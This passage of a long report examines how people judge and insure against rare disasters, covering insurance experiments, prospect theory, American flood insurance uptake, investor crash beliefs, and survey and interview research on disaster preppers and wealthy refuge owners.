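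Bunker owners who value secrecy are unlikely to volunteer, and those who do may be friendlier than the rest. The misdelivered letter avoids this problem because nobody has to agree to take part. It would work for a retired detective with a bunker in South Dakota if the researcher sent the letter to his ordinary home, but not for a billionaire, whose post is probably opened by an assistant.

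## How people insure against rare disasters

Refuge owners are hard to study, but researchers have observed many other people deciding whether to pay for protection against an unlikely loss. Most are students or homeowners, and few are rich. Their choices still help in judging refuge owners, since a billionaire's bunker may look extravagant partly because other people spend too little on protection against rare disasters.

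### Insurance in the laboratory

In the 1970s the American government sold heavily subsidised flood insurance, but few homeowners bought it. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) looked for the reason in a series of experiments, reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*. Participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns, knowing they would lose points if it was blue unless they had bought insurance. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue and the loss was 1,000 points. In another, 250 in 1,000 were blue and the loss was 4 points. The premium was always 1 point, equal to the average loss, so a risk-averse person would most want to insure against the 1,000-point loss. Participants instead preferred to insure against the small, likely losses.

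The psychologists discussed two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Or each extra point lost may hurt less than the one before, so that losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. People's accounts of their own decisions favour the threshold explanation. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, recall that participants and homeowners said they weren't inclined to worry about unlikely hazards. The psychologists found this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and couldn't live productively if they worried about every remote danger. People also seemed to like policies that paid out often, because they thought of insurance as an investment.

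Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *To Insure or not to Insure* (Theil, 2000) describes an experiment by Hershey and Schoemaker that used money instead of points and found the opposite preference. It also describes one by Loubergé and Outreville, in which people preferred to insure against rare, large losses when they saw the questions one at a time, but had no clear preference when they saw them together. Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna six risks like those in the urns, stating the losses in money and the probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand. About 60% wanted insurance against the 1-in-1,000 loss, but only 28% wanted it against the 1-in-4 loss. Theil concluded that the preference found in 1977 came from that experiment's unusual design.

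Even so, about 40% of the students in Vienna turned down fairly priced protection against the largest loss. They were only filling in a questionnaire, so they lost nothing by giving a wrong answer.

### Paying nothing or far too much

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the average loss except at 1%, where the average loss was 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40, bids at 1% split in a similar way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

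An average can hide a split like this. If half of a group bids nothing to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40 and the other half bids 80 cents, the average bid is 40 cents, which is exactly the fair price, although nobody offered it. Experience does little to correct the people who bid nothing, because a loss with a 1% chance in each round has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 rounds.

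*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a split similar to the one over a $40 loss, but in an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. The version with vague probabilities is the closest of these experiments to a refuge buyer's position, since nobody can give an exact probability for the collapse of society.

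The split also appears outside the laboratory. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, a review of the research, lists it among the ways real customers depart from economic theory, along with their eagerness to insure against small losses. Refuge buyers may be no more worried than other people who bid too much, but rich enough to buy an estate instead of tinned food.

### How people weight small chances

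The best-known explanation for the high bids is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. They proposed that people choose as if they multiplied each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. Small probabilities get too much weight, which they thought might help explain why people like both insurance and gambling (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979, *Prospect theory*).

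In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later measured these weights by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the average loss was $4. A 50% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as losing $42 for certain, which is less than the average loss of $50. These students would therefore overpay for insurance against the unlikely loss but refuse a fair price for insurance against the more likely one.

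The weight that fits their answers about losses is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

where p is the probability of the loss. If p is 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.0417 and the bottom is 1.051, so the weight is about 0.04. People therefore treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%. They treat a 5% chance as about 11%, but a 50% chance as only 45%.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size. They estimated that pain is proportional to the size of the loss raised to the power of 0.88, so losing 1,000 points feels about 437 times as bad as losing one. Multiplying this pain by the decision weight predicts how bad each urn risk should feel. The table sets the cost of insurance at 1 and compares these predictions with the choices Theil's students made.

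| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Predicted badness of the risk | Students who wanted insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.67 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 2.65 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.28 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.56 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.29 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 0.99 | 28.2% |

Insurance should seem worth buying whenever the predicted figure is above 1. The theory puts the six risks in the same order as the students in Vienna did, and in the opposite order to the participants in 1977. But it can't explain why 40% of the students refused insurance against a risk that should have felt almost four times as bad as the premium.

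Weighting of this kind could make a poor purchase seem attractive. The billionaire's $10 million refuge costs $0.7 million a year. On the specialists' estimate of a 0.24% yearly chance of nuclear war, it cuts the owner's yearly chance of dying in such a war from 0.096% to 0.048%, which is worth only about $240,000 a year. But weighted this way, those two probabilities count as about 0.82% and 0.51%, so the refuge would seem to be worth about $1.5 million a year, and the billionaire could buy it even while accepting the specialists' estimate.

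This example applies the formula far outside the range in which it was tested. Tversky and Kahneman say the formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they tested none below 1%. Many people may treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero.

The same weights make unreliable protection unattractive. A refuge that removed the danger would seem worth about $4.1 million a year to the billionaire, but one that halved the danger would seem worth much less than half of that. *Probabilistic Insurance* reports a similar attitude among survey respondents, who wanted more than 20% off the premium if a policy had a 1% chance of not paying. A refuge is far more likely to fail than that. Sellers therefore have a good reason not to discuss the risk of failure, and some buyers don't seem to have thought about it, such as the man who planned an underground pool without working out how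 to keep it chlorinated.

### Learning from experience

People often do the reverse when they learn about a risk from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the possible results and their probabilities. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real money.

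One of the choices was much like buying insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. In another choice, students could take a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points or a 25% chance of winning 3. The rarer prize was chosen by 64% of those who read the description and 12% of those who pressed the buttons.

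The main reason was that students didn't press the buttons often enough. They typically took about 15 samples, roughly seven from each button, and a result with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven tries. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. Researchers disagree about whether small samples are the whole explanation. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for the small samples.

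Small samples alone could cause the problem for homeowners. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years, so most people could live in such a house for decades without seeing a flood.

Most wealthy preppers know about societal collapse only from description, such as news articles, films and conversations with friends. This may help explain why they give it more weight than many homeowners give to floods. JC Cole, who saw the Soviet system collapse before he started planning armed farms, is an exception. But nearly everyone else in America also knows about nuclear war only from description, and most have no shelter. Participants in the experiments saw the probability and had to choose, but ordinary people can go through life without ever deciding whether to buy a bunker.

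### Flood insurance in America

American home insurance doesn't normally cover floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy, usually from the federal government. MoneyGeek, a personal finance website, counted 4.45 million federal policies at the end of August 2026, in a country with 145.3 million homes. The number was 4.58 million in December 2025, according to GAO's *Flood Risk Mitigation* (2026), and about 5.5 million in 2007.

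Private insurers have replaced some of the lost federal policies. NAIC's *Private Flood Insurance Data* (2026), from the association of state insurance regulators, lists 683,000 private policies at the end of 2025, though the true number is probably about 100,000 higher because one company seems to have misreported its figures. Federal and private policies together would cover at most about 3.6% of American homes, and some of those policies insure businesses.

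At least 23.5 million US properties could flood within the next three decades, according to Claims Journal's *New Report Finds 77% of At-Risk Homes Outside FEMA Zones Have No Flood Insurance* (2025). More than three-quarters of them would be uninsured even if every flood insurance policy covered one of them. In the part of North Carolina that Hurricane Helene flooded in 2024, fewer than 1% of homes had federal flood insurance, according to Insurance Business' *Only about 4% of US homeowners have flood insurance*. The low national rate alone doesn't prove neglect, since people on high ground may not need flood insurance.

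Some of these people were badly informed. Nearly 70% of those without a policy told Neptune, a flood insurer, that the main reason was that they saw no risk. Many homeowners also wrongly assume that their ordinary insurance covers floods. Neptune benefits if people think they need more insurance, but MoneyGeek's figures suggest that the official maps are poor too. In 20 states, it reports, more than 70% of expected flood losses fall outside the zones the government marks as high-risk. A homeowner who trusts the map may be making a reasonable decision based on bad information.

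Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, combined housing data from 20 states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts with more than 70 million flood insurance contracts. In high-risk flood zones, more than 40% of homeowners had no flood insurance, even though it cost only about two-thirds of what they could expect to receive in claims. For example, an owner who could expect average claims of $1,500 a year would have paid about $1,000 a year for insurance.

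Wagner then estimated what owners would pay, using price rises that Congress had ordered for some older houses. Only about half were willing to pay a fair price, although in standard theory every risk-averse owner would. Mistakes such as underestimating the risk seemed to matter more than the other explanations Wagner considered, such as a lack of ready money or an expectation that the government would help. Some owners had policies only because their mortgage required it, so voluntary demand was probably even lower.

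The price comparison is somewhat disputed. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, says most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more than the government's own estimate of their expected damage, to cover the programme's running costs. Going without insurance is easier to defend at that price. But Wagner compared prices with expected payouts in the high-risk zones, and GAO says the law requires premiums that don't fully reflect flood risk.

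Homeowners take some account of risk when deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found strong evidence that, where insurance was voluntary, owners with more risk than their premiums reflected were more likely to buy it. Wagner found that, at the same price, demand was 25% lower among owners of houses built high enough to meet the flood rules.

### After the water goes down

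Gallagher examined flood insurance after 643 large floods. In the towns they hit, the share of people with insurance rose by up to 9%, so a town with 100 insured families would gain about nine more. The increase then faded, and after nine years it was too small to distinguish from zero. The price of insurance hardly changed after a flood. Most towns already had decades of flood records, so people could learn very little about their risk from one more flood.

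People also bought insurance after seeing floods on television. In towns that stayed dry but shared local television stations with a flooded area, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded area itself. Distance from the flood made no difference, and neither did whether the two places had a similar history of flooding. For most of these people, the news contained no useful information about their own homes.

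The increase may fade because people forget or because they move away. Gallagher found that it disappeared faster in growing towns, where a larger share of residents had arrived since the flood. Either way, people were reacting to recent events instead of the whole record of floods.

A family that buys flood insurance after a flood has to pay for it again every year, and may let it lapse once the fear fades. A bunker bought during a war scare will still be there 20 years later, so the number of people with bunkers could grow with each scare, even if nobody stayed frightened for long.

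The same risk can also seem more serious when considered over a longer period. Slovic and colleagues point out that a 1% yearly chance of flooding amounts to a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. Describing a risk this way makes people more interested in protection. A 0.24% yearly chance of nuclear war amounts to about 9% over 40 years. Someone deciding whether to build a refuge is more likely to think in decades than someone renewing an insurance policy, so the refuge could seem more urgent even to someone who judges the odds correctly.

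### The cost of finding out

*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that people may leave their homes uninsured even if they are capable of weighing up the risk. Finding out how large the risk is takes time and effort, and they don't bother if it seems small enough.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a one in ten chance that flood insurance would be worth $400 a year more than it costs, and that otherwise it wouldn't be worth buying. Finding out is then worth an average of $40 a year. If that would take a weekend of reading maps and comparing quotes, many sensible people wouldn't bother. They would go uninsured without having estimated the risk or decided that it was acceptable.

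This explains why people can overweight a 1% chance in the laboratory and ignore one at home. In the laboratory, the experimenter tells them the probability, so they don't have to research it. The explanation works less well for the homeowners in Wagner's high-risk zones. Gallagher notes that buyers there receive flood documents when they buy, so they need little research to learn that they are at risk.

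Researching shelters is a much smaller obstacle for the very rich. A billionaire can pay someone to compare them, and may have so much money at stake that the research is easily worth its cost. Tim Chang's dinners, where investors compared backup plans, also made it easier to learn about refuges. But friends who already own a refuge and salesmen who want to sell one are likely to give a one-sided account, which could lead people to overestimate the danger.

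### Investors and stock-market crashes

The best evidence on how wealthy people judge rare disasters comes from surveys about stock-market crashes. Since 1989 the Yale economist Robert Shiller has asked wealthy individuals and institutions, in separate surveys, how likely a severe crash is in the next six months. According to getAbstract's summary of the research, crashes like those of 1929 and 1987 have had about a 1% chance of happening in any six months. In nearly 10,000 responses collected by 2015, investors put the chance far higher on average.

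Investors' estimates of the chance of a crash remained high even in calm markets. Apollo's *A record-high share of investors think there is less than 10% probability* (2024) charts the share who put that chance below 10%. The share reached a record in 2024 but was still less than half, so most investors put the chance at 10% or more, at least ten times the historical rate.

Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2016), in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, found that investors gave higher estimates of the chance of a crash after the financial press drew attention to bad days in the market, and also after earthquakes, which have very little bearing on that chance. In a later paper, *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, the same economists used a language model to assess the emotions in investors' written answers. Greater fear of a crash than economic conditions could explain was strongly associated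 with negative feelings.

A smaller survey produced a similar result. Elm Wealth (2025), an investment firm, asked its clients how likely American shares were to fall by 30% within 12 months, according to Banking News, a Greek financial website. Their average estimate was about 30%. Elm calculated that prices in the options market, where investors can buy protection against such a fall, implied a chance of only 8%. Even that may be too high, because people usually pay more for protection than it returns on average.

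People don't fully act on these fears. Goetzmann and colleagues found that less money went into investment funds when fear of a crash was higher, but most people who answer such surveys still own shares. Someone who really believed they had a 30% chance of losing 30% of their money within a year would need to expect very good returns if no crash came to justify keeping it in shares. Saying that a disaster is likely is also much easier than spending $10 million to prepare for it.

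These surveys show that wealthy investors overestimate the risk of at least one rare disaster. They don't show that wealth is the reason, because professionals investing other people's money did the same. Shares are also in the news every day, so people who never think about floods may still have strong opinions about crashes.

### Rich people without wills

Wealthy people also neglect some ordinary precautions. The insurer Chubb (2025) surveyed 1,000 North Americans with at least $1.5 million to invest, most of whom had more than $5 million in assets. It found that 74% had no estate plan and nearly half had no will. Some of those without a plan had more than $25 million.

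The missing wills show that rich people can put off a cheap and useful task, perhaps because it is unpleasant to think about and because their heirs would suffer most of the consequences. They aren't evidence about how people prepare for rare events, since death is certain.

Chubb's survey figures on extra liability insurance are more relevant. This insurance covers court-ordered damages above the limit of a person's ordinary policy, an unlikely but potentially ruinous loss. In the survey, 81% of respondents had no such cover, and only about 4% had more than $3 million of it. Chubb sells this insurance, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap in coverage, but the gap is large.

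Chubb found that 83% of the same people were increasing their insurance against bad weather and 86% were improving their homes, with changes such as fire-resistant roofs and generators. They may have been responding to a real increase in danger, or to storms and fires they had recently seen on the news, which rarely makes lawsuits against rich people look as dramatic.

A careful person would normally start with the cheapest protection against the most likely serious losses, so someone who buys a refuge but has no will or liability insurance does not seem to be insuring carefully. Some gaps in a rich person's insurance are reasonable, however. A billionaire can afford to replace a burnt house and might be able to pay a large court award, though such an award could ruin someone with $5 million. Not having a will is harder to justify at any level of wealth.

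The survey didn't cover refuges, so it can't show whether their owners are among those without wills. Refuge owners might be unusually thorough people who have both a refuge and a will. Gropper and Kuhnen's finding that wealthier Americans have better life insurance also counts against the idea that the rich are generally careless. Chubb surveyed only wealthy people, so its figures can't show whether they neglect these things more than other people do.

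### Too much worry or too little

The evidence suggests that rich people overestimate some rare dangers and that many ordinary people neglect others. The evidence of neglect is stronger, because the homeowners Wagner studied turned down real insurance priced below its expected payout, while the evidence that the rich worry too much comes mainly from what investors say about shares. Both tendencies also appear among students with the same information and similar amounts of money, so wealth isn't needed to explain either. Whether someone builds a bunker or goes without flood insurance may depend as much on which danger they have been thinking about as on how rich they are.

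In Pearls and Irritations' *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can’t predict the next global catastrophe*, Michael Cohen, a writer in Sydney, argues that billionaires give too much weight to nuclear war and other disasters because they are easy to picture. He attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Cohen thinks the comfort of wealth makes this worse, because people with few immediate worries turn to remote ones and have more to lose.

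Vivid dangers affect people's judgment. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought murder killed more Americans than diabetes, when the opposite was true. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many. Vividness could also explain the effects of television on flood insurance and of earthquakes on fear of a crash.

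But Cohen presents no data on refuge owners, and vividness affects people at every level of wealth. Millions of people have seen films about nuclear war without buying a shelter. If comfort made people more easily frightened, wealthy people should react more strongly than others to the same news, but none of these studies tests whether they do. A simpler explanation is that rich people are no more frightened than anyone else but can afford to do more about it.

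The timing of purchases partly supports Cohen's explanation. Sellers reported a surge of interest during the war with Iran, as we would expect if he is right. But applications for New Zealand's investor visa hardly changed after the first strikes. Applying for a visa takes more time and paperwork than phoning a bunker company, so a brief fright may produce more enquiries than purchases.

Cohen also needs to show that owners overestimate the danger, since someone can buy a refuge while thinking they will probably never need it. Yishan Wong said preppers considered collapse unlikely but very severe. Some of the cheaper refuges can be reasonable purchases even if collapse is unlikely. Cohen himself compares refuges to the insurance other people buy against ordinary risks, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as evidence of bad judgment.

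His claim that the rich ignore slow dangers such as inequality is wrong about at least some of them, since the people Evan Osnos interviewed talked about inequality more than about nuclear war.

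## Surveys of who prepares and why

About half of American adults consider themselves prepared for a disaster, but only about one in 13 say they could live at home for a month without outside help. The first figure comes from the *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024) by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. FEMA has run the survey every year since 2013, and 7,604 people answered it online in early 2023.

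### What households do

In the year before the survey, 48% of people had assembled or updated emergency supplies, 37% had made a plan and 32% had saved money for emergencies. Only 12% had planned anything with their neighbours, so most people prepare alone, as critics complain that billionaires do.

These figures show what people did in one year, not the supplies they already have. A family that stocked up in 2019 and has done nothing since wouldn't count towards the 48%, while one that replaced some torch batteries might. The answers also change quickly. Only 33% reported working on their supplies in 2022, but *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness*, a re-analysis of FEMA's data, gives a figure of 46.7% for 2021. Small differences between years or groups therefore mean little.

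FEMA found that "socioeconomically disadvantaged" people were less prepared for disasters than everyone else. The term means an income below the federal poverty line, according to NLIHC's *Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Households Are Less Prepared for Disasters* (2024).

| Action in the past year | Below the poverty line | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled or updated supplies | 41% | 50% |
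| Made the home safer | 30% | 38% |
| Saved for a rainy day | 24% | 35% |
| Documented and insured property | 21% | 33% |
| Made a plan | 37% | 38% |
| Signed up for alerts | 34% | 37% |
| Learned evacuation routes | 31% | 31% |
| Tested a family communication plan | 19% | 18% |

Poor people took free precautions about as often as everyone else but took expensive ones less often. They seem to think about disasters as much as better-off people do but have less to spend on preparing. Home ownership may explain part of the gap, since renters usually can't strengthen a roof and often have less property to insure. FEMA's key findings don't compare owners with renters.

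People who had been through a disaster, or whose family had, were also more likely to have prepared. Of this group, 92% had taken at least one of the 12 actions FEMA asked about, compared with 78% of the rest.

Whether people prepare may depend more on how badly a disaster affected them than on whether they experienced one. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, an August 2026 paper, cites Finnish research in which households recently harmed by storms were more likely to prepare than unharmed ones. It also cites evidence that people stockpile more after a severe hurricane than after a mild one, and that a false alarm can make them prepare less.

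FEMA also asked about particular dangers. It asked everyone about pandemics, and for each of the other dangers it surveyed about 500 people in the areas most at risk.

| Danger | Had experienced it | Thought it likely to affect them | Worked on supplies for it in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 83% | 96% | 53% |
| Earthquake | 61% | 77% | 39% |
| Pandemic | 77% | 82% | 36% |
| Coastal flooding | 27% | 60% | 26% |
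| River flooding | 26% | 43% | 20% |
| Radiological emergency | 14% | 48% | 16% |

Of these, a radiological emergency is closest to the dangers that people build refuges for. Almost half of those asked thought one was likely to affect them, but only 16% had worked on supplies for it. People at risk of river flooding thought a flood was less likely to affect them but prepared slightly more often.

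New Zealanders, whose country some rich Americans have chosen as a refuge, show a similar gap between belief and action. *When disaster strikes, will your household have a plan?* (2026) reports a survey by New Zealand's National Emergency Management Agency in which 89% of people said it was important that their household could manage alone for several days in a large emergency. Fewer than half had taken any steps to prepare in the past year, even though preparedness was at a five-year high. The most common reason people gave for not preparing was cost. The agency's director, Dave Gawn, said that making a plan is free and that supplies can come later.

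### How many preppers there are

The usual estimate of more than 20 million American preppers comes from Chris Ellis, a US Army colonel who studies them. He bases it on answers people gave FEMA about how long they could live at home without power, water or transport. He counts people who say 31 days or more as "resilient citizens". Reason (2024) quotes his estimate of 14.9 million for 2020, or nearly 6% of adults. Within that group, the number who could last at least 97 days rose from 4 million in 2017 to 6.7 million in 2020.

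In an article about his book *Resilient Citizens*, Ellis (2025) writes that the total has grown from under 10 million to over 20 million. That is an increase from about 4% of adults to about 7.5%. Roughly half of the increase came between 2017 and 2020.

Ellis's definition is clear, but it doesn't match what most people mean by a prepper. A farmer with a well, a wood stove and a full freezer counts, even if he has never thought about societal collapse. Philippe Briggs, the retired detective with a year's food in his South Dakota bunker, lives in Las Vegas, so he counts only if he could also last a month there. A Manhattan banker who owns a silo flat in Kansas might not count.

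Respondents are also guessing how long they could last. Few have tested themselves by going a week without running water, and a family of four needs about 120 gallons for a month at the commonly advised gallon per person per day. Careless answers can also distort online surveys when the group of interest is small. If one respondent in 50 carelessly picked the longest time on the list, that alone would add about 5 million preppers to a national estimate. A steady error rate would inflate the total without creating the upward trend, so the growth is more believable than the exact number.

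A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. Mills (2018), in *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns*, cites estimates from 2013 and 2017 that three to five million Americans were prepping. He defines prepping as preparing for medium- or long-term survival and for dangers beyond natural disasters, such as terrorist attacks and wars. Ellis's method would have counted at least twice as many people in 2017, many of whom may never have called themselves preppers.

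Even Ellis's larger group is a small minority. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, a short summary of FEMA's 2024 survey, notes that many people have supplies but few could last more than two weeks without water or power. In the same survey, 72% of respondents expected aid from family and friends after a disaster and 53% expected it from government, according to American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness* (2025).

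### Precaution among preppers

Michael Mills, a researcher at the University of Kent, wanted to know whether preppers expect the world to end. Earlier writers had claimed they do, mostly based on television programmes. In 2014 he interviewed 39 preppers in 18 states, typically staying with a family for three or four days. He looked through their supplies, trained with them in medical skills and helped to butcher livestock.

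Almost all of the 39 preppers expected any disaster to be temporary. Ray thought most damage would be repaired reasonably well within a few months and that the authorities were "gonna get it fixed eventually". They also weren't sure that anything would happen. Monica, in New Mexico, said she didn't think she would ever need her supplies. Ten called prepping an "insurance policy", and another compared it to wearing a seatbelt.

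Their supplies support what they said. Most had enough for no more than a few months, much less than someone would need if they were certain that civilisation was about to end. They kept them in garages, in spare bedrooms and under the stairs. One married couple had a bunker, and none of the others had or wanted one.

These preppers listed a range of disasters they were preparing for, namely terrorism, war, disease, the failure of the power grid, natural disasters and economic collapse. No single disaster seemed particularly likely to them, but they thought the combined risk was too large to dismiss. This is reasonable, because if five independent dangers each have a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one will happen that year is about 1%. Supplies that help in all five are worth roughly five times as much as supplies that help in only one.

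But the news also shaped the list. Without being asked about them, 32 of the 39 told Mills about Ebola and the terrorist group ISIS, the two biggest disaster stories at the time. All of them said that news coverage of earlier disasters had influenced their decision to start preparing, and they mentioned Hurricane Katrina most often. Homeowners similarly bought flood insurance after seeing floods on local television.

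Mills recruited his volunteers through prepping websites, and people who agree to have a researcher stay in their house are probably more sociable and less secretive than other preppers. They also had a reason to sound sensible. Clint, in New Mexico, asked whether Mills thought he was "paranoid or crazy". Mills's evidence is enough to show that many preppers are cautious people expecting a temporary emergency, but 39 volunteers can't be used to estimate what proportion are.

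### Distrust and a dark view of people

Psychologists who measured beliefs with questionnaires reached less flattering conclusions. In *On Post-apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs*, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) developed a scale of how strongly people expect a collapse and think they should prepare for one. They tested it in seven studies with a total of 1,034 people, and compared some self-identified preppers with people who didn't prepare.

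People who scored high on belief in prepping tended to be less agreeable and less humble, and more cynical, paranoid and inclined to believe in conspiracies. They were also more conservative and scored higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for some social groups ranking above others. These findings are the closest the research comes to directly supporting the disconnect argument, because they link belief in prepping to a low opinion of other people.

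The scale itself may produce some of these links. One of its statements, quoted in Kaslon (2019), measures whether people think it is important to prepare for the collapse of society "by stockpiling guns and ammunition". American conservatives are more likely to own guns, and someone who wants ammunition for a collapse presumably expects trouble from other people. A statement about storing water might produce much weaker links with conservatism and distrust.

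Kaslon gave the four statements about prepping to 206 students. Their average score was 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly toward agreement, so a fairly high score isn't unusual. The answers also had a reliability of only 0.54, where 1 is perfect consistency and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Students who agreed with one statement often didn't agree with the others, which makes it harder to say what the total score measures.

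Fetterman and colleagues also followed people from day to day and found that belief in the need to prepare was associated with bad daily experiences and with global political events. A person may therefore feel more need to prepare after a bad day at work, which suggests that the belief partly reflects mood rather than a settled view of humanity.

Anxiety might explain some of the distrust. Smith and Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, point out that Fetterman and colleagues didn't measure mental health and that nobody had tested whether prepping is linked to anxiety. They note that distrusting people and dwelling on bad outcomes can both be signs of anxiety. If they are right, some preppers who seem hostile may mainly be frightened, and they can still care a great deal about others.

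The interviews and the questionnaires contradict each other less than they seem to. Mills asked practising preppers what they expected, while Fetterman and colleagues mostly measured how far people agreed that others should prepare. Someone can distrust strangers and still expect the power to come back in a month, or agree that people should stockpile ammunition without having any supplies themselves. Mills's evidence is better for judging how people prepare because he saw the supplies. The questionnaires are more useful for understanding attitudes to other people, which Mills didn't measure.

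Research in Europe fits both accounts. Sinclair, Campbell and Browne (2019) found in *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* that European preppers worried about everyday systems failing and distrusted the institutions that run them. A questionnaire about cynicism may measure both distrust of a government's competence and dislike of one's neighbours, which are different attitudes.

### Worry without supplies

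Many more people worry about catastrophe than prepare for a long one. Mills cites a 2017 Chapman University survey in which 44.4% of Americans feared economic collapse and 35.7% feared a collapse of the electrical grid. By Ellis's count, only about 4% of adults that year could have lasted a month at home without power.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said they believed humanity was living in the end times.

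About 7.5% of adults say they could last a month at home. Even if all of them worry about AI, roughly nine in ten adults who worry about AI couldn't last that long. At least four in five adults who believe in the end times couldn't either.

This gap doesn't prove that people are careless or insincere. It is easy to tell a pollster that you are somewhat concerned, and "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to dread. Tinned food would also do little against an AI capable of killing everyone, and someone who expects God to end the world may think prayer is a better preparation than a generator. In terms of the break-even calculation, these people may think catastrophe is quite likely but that supplies would hardly improve their chance of surviving it. FEMA found a milder version of this attitude towards ordinary disasters. Only half of adults both believed preparing would help and felt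 confident they could do it.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues in which the details of people's apocalyptic beliefs predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. Earlier researchers had suggested that believers care less about the future, but the UCI School of Social Ecology says the new results show a more varied pattern. A refuge owner who expects collapse might therefore still want to prevent it, like Henry, the AI researcher who was building a shelter against a pathogen while working to make AI safer.

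### Countries that ask everyone to prepare

Some European governments treat preparation as part of being a good citizen. In November 2024 Sweden began posting a new edition of its booklet *In Case of Crisis or War* to every household. It advises people to prepare to manage on their own for at least a week. Finnish authorities and voluntary organisations ask households to be ready to do so for three days. Finland also has about 50,500 shelters with room for some 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, because the law requires owners of large new buildings to provide them. Many serve as car parks or sports halls in peacetime.

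Switzerland goes furthest, with a policy since the 1960s of having a shelter place for every resident. It now has about 9 million places for about 9 million people. Many are in the basements of ordinary homes and blocks of flats, where residents use them for storage. People who build new housing generally have to include a shelter or pay towards public ones. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed that people throughout the European Union should have enough supplies for at least 72 hours.

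A Swiss family's concrete room under its house is similar to what an American shelter company sells, but it differs morally. The fairness claim has little force against it because the neighbours have shelter places too, so nobody has to decide whether to bar the door against them, as L. C. McHugh imagined in 1961. The claim that shelters give their owners an incentive to neglect public protection also has little force, because the Swiss shelter is part of that protection.

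A distant refuge would look worse in these countries than a shelter at home. Sweden officially advises people to store food, and its law requires everyone living there between the ages of 16 and 70 to contribute to the country's defence if war comes. A Swede who flew to a farmhouse in New Zealand as war began would be leaving that duty to others.

American officials also ask people to prepare, though they mostly leave them to do it alone. Joshua, a prepper Mills interviewed, became more interested after learning that FEMA recommended keeping two weeks of water. In 2003 the government's Citizen Corps programme suggested duct tape and plastic sheeting against chemical attacks, and the government's public health agency later published a comic about a zombie pandemic to encourage preparation. Experts quoted in the American press still distinguish sensible supplies from doomsday prepping. *Be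 prepared for everything* (Santucci and Yancey-Bragg, 2026) reports these experts' advice that people don't necessarily need bunkers or months of supplies but should always keep a stash of essentials.

### Whether the rich prepare differently

None of these surveys can describe very rich people. The United States has roughly 900 to 1,000 billionaires among about 265 million adults, so an annual random sample the size of FEMA's would include one about every 35 to 40 years. When FEMA's key findings divide people by annual income, the higher group starts at $25,000, so it includes bus drivers as well as billionaires. Any comparison between the wealthy and other people has to set these surveys and Mills's interviews beside what a few wealthy people have told reporters.

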